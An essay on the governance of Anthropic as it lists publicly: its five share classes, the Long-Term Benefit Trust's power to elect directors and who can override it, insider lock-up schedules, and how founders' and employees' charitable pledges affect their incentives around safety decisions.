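Anthropic separates ownership from votes more thoroughly than most companies do. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of its prospectus, describes five classes of common stock:

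| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% together | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
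| E | Staff other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares. Amazon has also agreed to limit its stake to 12%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Large investors can still have influence without votes. For example, Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets.

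Anthropic's Class F stock is a single share, which the founders vote by majority. Four founders, who together own about 5% of the company, can therefore decide any general vote. If no majority of founders agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

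Anthropic asked its shareholders to give the founders this power only shortly before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Without it, new shareholders could have outvoted the founders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, or closer to 1.3% counting all options and the new shares.

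### How the trust chooses directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, much as the trustees of early savings banks did. In October 2026 four seats were filled. The chair was Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the others were the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

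*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trustees to elect a gradually increasing number of directors. They now choose four of the seven, and the founders' share determines who fills the other three seats.

The trust's majority on the board is a single seat, so one vacancy removes it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) notes that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. Until the trustees filled the seat, they could lose any vote in which the board split along these lines.

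The trustees must also get advance notice of some decisions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier version of the charter gave them five days' notice before a sale of half or more of the voting power. Notice lets the trustees lobby their directors or replace them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. If the trust can stop them, it probably does so through its directors. At OpenAI, by contrast, a safety committee can itself stop the release of a model.

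### Who can overrule the trust

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company called the trust experimental when it created it and allowed large majorities of shareholders to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority has changed over time. Longterm Wiki reports that from November 2025 the charter required either 85% of all voting power or a process that included approval by 75% of the founders' voting common stock. The founders hold roughly equal stakes, so 75% would have meant six of the seven.

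In the September 2026 charter, by contrast, loops found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust, and converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trustees' agreement. He concluded that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. He also pointed to a voting agreement that might bind the trust to choose directors in particular ways, and asked Anthropic to publish both agreements.

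The prospectus came out three weeks later. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E stock carries votes only on limited matters, presumably including this one.

On this reading, outside investors own most of the company but cannot remove the trust on their own, while the founders and staff together can, although they own only about a quarter. The trust is therefore well protected against shareholders who want faster profits but poorly protected against the people it is supposed to watch. The founders and staff would need each other's votes, which is some protection, but both groups gain from a higher share price.

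The purpose clause has similar protection. Under Delaware's default rules, the founders' 50.1% would be enough to end Anthropic's public benefit status, but the board would have to propose the change first. The directors the trust elects are the main obstacle to Anthropic dropping that status, as xAI did.

### When insiders can sell

Thrift managers once had to hold their shares for three years, and John Hancock's executives for two. Anthropic's limits are shorter. Novaknown and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, set out the main dates:

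- Employees and other insiders could sell 10% of their restricted shares from the first trade. Employees can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026.
- Larger holders can begin selling on December 15, 2026, starting with 1.8% of their shares.
- Most remaining restrictions end within 180 days, or sooner if results for the first quarter of 2027 come out first.
- The founders can sell 29% of their shares after about 180 days. The rest become free after at most a year, or earlier if results for the third quarter of 2027 come out.

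Such limits mainly protect the new shareholders from a flood of stock and do little for the mission. A manager who must wait six months to sell has a reason to want a high share price throughout the wait. A rule that spread sales over many years, on a schedule fixed in advance, would probably be better for the mission, because no single launch or delay would much affect what a seller received.

### What giving the shares away changes

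Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth about $112 billion at the offer price. According to Canelakes, the prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided when to give or to whom.

The staff's commitments to give are firmer. About half of the employees take part in a program in which Anthropic adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges and one for every share a newer employee pledges. The terms are in plan documents that Anthropic filed with the SEC. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match would add $53 billion, at $95 a share. Employees cannot take back shares they have already put into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose donor recommends grants.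 But the fund has no deadline for passing the money to a working charity.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares into its Public Benefit Fund. The company owns the fund, so this is a weaker commitment than a gift to an independent charity. The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline, which TechCrunch reports is the offer price. It could therefore make the first addition at about $124.50 a share, when 2% would be worth about $45 billion.

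A pledge reduces a founder's personal interest in the share price but doesn't remove it. If the price falls by $10, a founder with 237 million shares loses about $2.4 billion. If he is certain to give away 80%, his own loss is about $470 million and his chosen charities lose the other $1.9 billion. If he cares about the charities, he will mind their loss too.

Matching strengthens the charitable interest in a higher share price. If a longer-serving employee pledges 10,000 shares, a $10 rise in the price would add $100,000 to the gift without the match and $400,000 with it. An employee who wants to fund work on AI safety then has an unselfish reason to want a faster launch, and may find that reason easier to act on than a selfish one.

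The founders lose hardly any control by giving away shares. Their 50.1% of the votes comes from the Class F share, and each founder could give away 98% of his or her stock and still help direct that share's votes, according to Lichtenberg. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. If the founders give away most of their stock, they will have less financial interest in the company's decisions but will be no more accountable for them.

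### Does the trust protect the mission better?

Supporters of Anthropic's structure can argue that it protects the mission better than a converted charity could. Its trustees hold no Anthropic stock, while OpenAI's foundation loses billions if its safety committee delays a profitable model. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise. Anthropic's founders chose the mission before there was any money in it, and investors bought shares knowing that they would have almost no say. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that limiting investors' say could shelter long-term research from demands for quick returns, although it also concentrates authority in a small group.

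The opposing view is that the listing has given Anthropic's insiders the same interest that earlier insiders had. Staff wanted a high price before the listing too, but now they can see the price every day and know when they can sell. If a safety delay cut the company's value by 5%, staff would lose about $12 billion and the founders about $7 billion at the offer price. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees defeated their board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have a formal vote. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus already plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He calls the trust a body for good governance, not AI safety.

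The first view seems right about outside investors, who have much less power over Anthropic's mission than OpenAI's investors had when they made their money conditional on a new structure. The second seems right about insiders. Anthropic also lacks an outside enforcer. California can sue to enforce the conditions OpenAI accepted in 2025, but no attorney general has a similar agreement with Anthropic.

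The best evidence would come from a decision that cost the company a lot of money. If the trust's directors delayed a model against management's wishes, and the founders and staff accepted it, the first view would look much stronger. An attempt to overrule or weaken the trust after such a delay would support the second. A long period without disagreement would fit both, because the trustees might agree with management or not dare to oppose it.

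Publishing the full trust and voting agreements would help sooner, since anyone could then check how many votes it takes to remove the trustees' powers. Anthropic's annual report on its public purpose could also help. The 2026 edition ends with commentary by the trust (Anthropic, 2026). If the trust criticized a particular decision there and a change followed, that would be more informative than general approval.

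Researchers could also compare the timing of Anthropic's model releases and delays with the dates when insiders become free to sell. If Anthropic tended to release models just before those dates and announce delays just after them, the share price would probably be influencing safety decisions. Carow and colleagues looked for similar signs of insiders' interests in thrift conversions. Anthropic will have only a handful of these sale dates, so even a clear pattern would be weak evidence, and researchers would have to allow for competitors' launches. A more direct test would compare how employees vote before and after they have sold or given away most of their stock, but only Anthropic could collect that information.
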